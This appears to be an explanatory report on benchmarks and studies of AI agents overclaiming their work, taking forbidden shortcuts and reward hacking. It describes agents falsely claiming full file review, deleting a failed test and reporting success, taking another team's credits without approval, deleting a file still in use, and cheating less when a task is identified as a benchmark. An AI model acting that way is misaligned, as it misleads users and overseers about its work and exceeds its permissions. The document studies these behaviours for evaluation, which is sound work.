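Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a benchmark that compares an agent's report with its log. Agents must review a set of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and explain what they covered. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. A file counts as opened if the agent saw even one line that appears only in that file.

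Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 test runs across twelve models. They explicitly and falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the unopened files in another 27.5%, and admitted the gap in only about a fifth. Overall, more than half of all reviews were misleading.

The models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews usually didn't mention the files it had missed, and only 10% contained an explicit false claim. Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews always addressed coverage, but 59% falsely claimed that it had read everything. Counting only false statements would have made Grok seem far more honest than counting omissions as well.

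Skipping files is sometimes sensible, and an agent that says it used a targeted search has done nothing wrong. The researchers hid defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The unopened files probably explain much of this difference, although the agents that opened everything may also have been more careful in general.

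The most serious cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests had been converted. The 2% isn't directly comparable with OverclaimBench's results, because OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap and uses tasks with many files to read.

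Even occasional false reports waste users' time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) studied cases in which coding agents later admitted that a report was wrong. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with the problem. Users probably never notice some other false reports, and those may do more damage.

In a safety evaluation, an agent's own account is weak evidence that it made the required checks. The log is better evidence, but it shows only that the agent opened a file, not that it used the contents.

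### What a shortcut shows about intent

An agent may take a shortcut because it is willing to break rules, because the instructions were vague, or because the task left no honest way to succeed. OverclaimBench measures only whether the report matches the log, so it doesn't have to determine the reason. The reason is harder to ignore for an evaluator who wants to predict how a model will behave elsewhere.

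In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to separate such explanations. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a service is about to run short of money, and the agent can request more or take credits from another team without approval. Each task has eight versions that vary, for example, how clear the rules are and whether the official procedure works.

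Changes like these can help an auditor tell explanations apart:

| Possible explanation | Change to the task | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were vague | State the rule clearly | The agent stops taking the shortcut |
| There was no honest way to succeed | Make the official procedure work | The agent uses the procedure |
| The agent took the shortcut out of habit or confusion | Make the shortcut useless | The agent still takes it |

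If an agent takes a useful shortcut even though a clear rule forbids it and the permitted procedure works, it probably puts finishing the task ahead of following the rule.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. The rules allowed the shortcut in a quarter of all runs, so the 5.1% is not purely a rate of rule-breaking.

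Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, so at least 33 of the 86 cases came from this version. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This doesn't suggest that the models were looking for chances to break rules. But an agent with no honest way to finish could still have stopped and reported the problem. Official procedures often fail in real offices, so an agent that breaks rules only when a procedure fails is still a risk. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes what the agent did and does not imply a particular cause.

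In seven of Kouremetis's runs with the severe instruction, the model mentioned the ban on cheating in its reasoning and then cheated anyway, so vague instructions can't explain those cases. They are only about 1% of the runs with that instruction, but the true share may be higher because a model can also ignore a rule without mentioning it.

Taking a shortcut can still be harmful when the task is flawed, particularly in training. A developer that rewards a model for exploiting a faulty grader may teach it to look for other faults. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests for shortcuts such as skipping verification steps. It found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. A related DeepSeek model with a different training history took shortcuts much less often on the same tasks.

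### Better values or fewer openings

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The tests used 25 scenarios, repeated five times each. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

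If each model had 125 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is a single run, and its true rate could be as high as about 4%. That makes it hard to distinguish from Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored 4.1% according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap between these three models and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

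All the models faced the same scenarios, so fewer openings for shortcuts can't explain the differences between them. But fewer openings could explain an apparent improvement over time. Kouremetis notes that closing openings in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut the number of exploits by 87.7%, with no change to the models. The falling violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro could also reflect fewer openings rather than better-behaved models, because the researchers didn't control for access to the solutions.

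A model may also cheat less because it can solve more tasks honestly. Suppose two models each take a shortcut on half the tasks they can't solve honestly. If the weaker model can't solve 60% of the tasks honestly, it will cheat on 30%. If the stronger model can't solve 10%, it will cheat on 5%. The stronger model cheats a sixth as often, although it is just as willing to cheat when it can't solve a task. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Blocking the honest route clearly increased shortcuts in the study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, but Kouremetis found no systematic relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

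Some models may also recognize the tests. In tentative experiments by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a sentence identified the task as part of a benchmark. In some runs, the model also gave a false account of the numbers in its own code, and it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, even though Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often on the benchmark.

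A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test hasn't become more trustworthy, and its low cheating rate could mislead a buyer more than the rate of an older model that looks honest. But recognizing a test doesn't prove bad intent, because a model may reasonably infer from "this is a benchmark" that the evaluator wants to see its own work.

To support a claim about better values, an evaluator should run the old and new models in the same environments, with the same openings for shortcuts, on tasks that neither can solve honestly. Some of these tasks should come from ordinary work and contain flaws that nobody planted. If the new model more often stops and reports that it can't finish, while the old one takes the shortcut, then greater ability and fewer openings can't explain the improvement. The evaluator would still have to check whether the new model had recognized that it was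 being tested, which gets harder as models get better at hiding what they notice.
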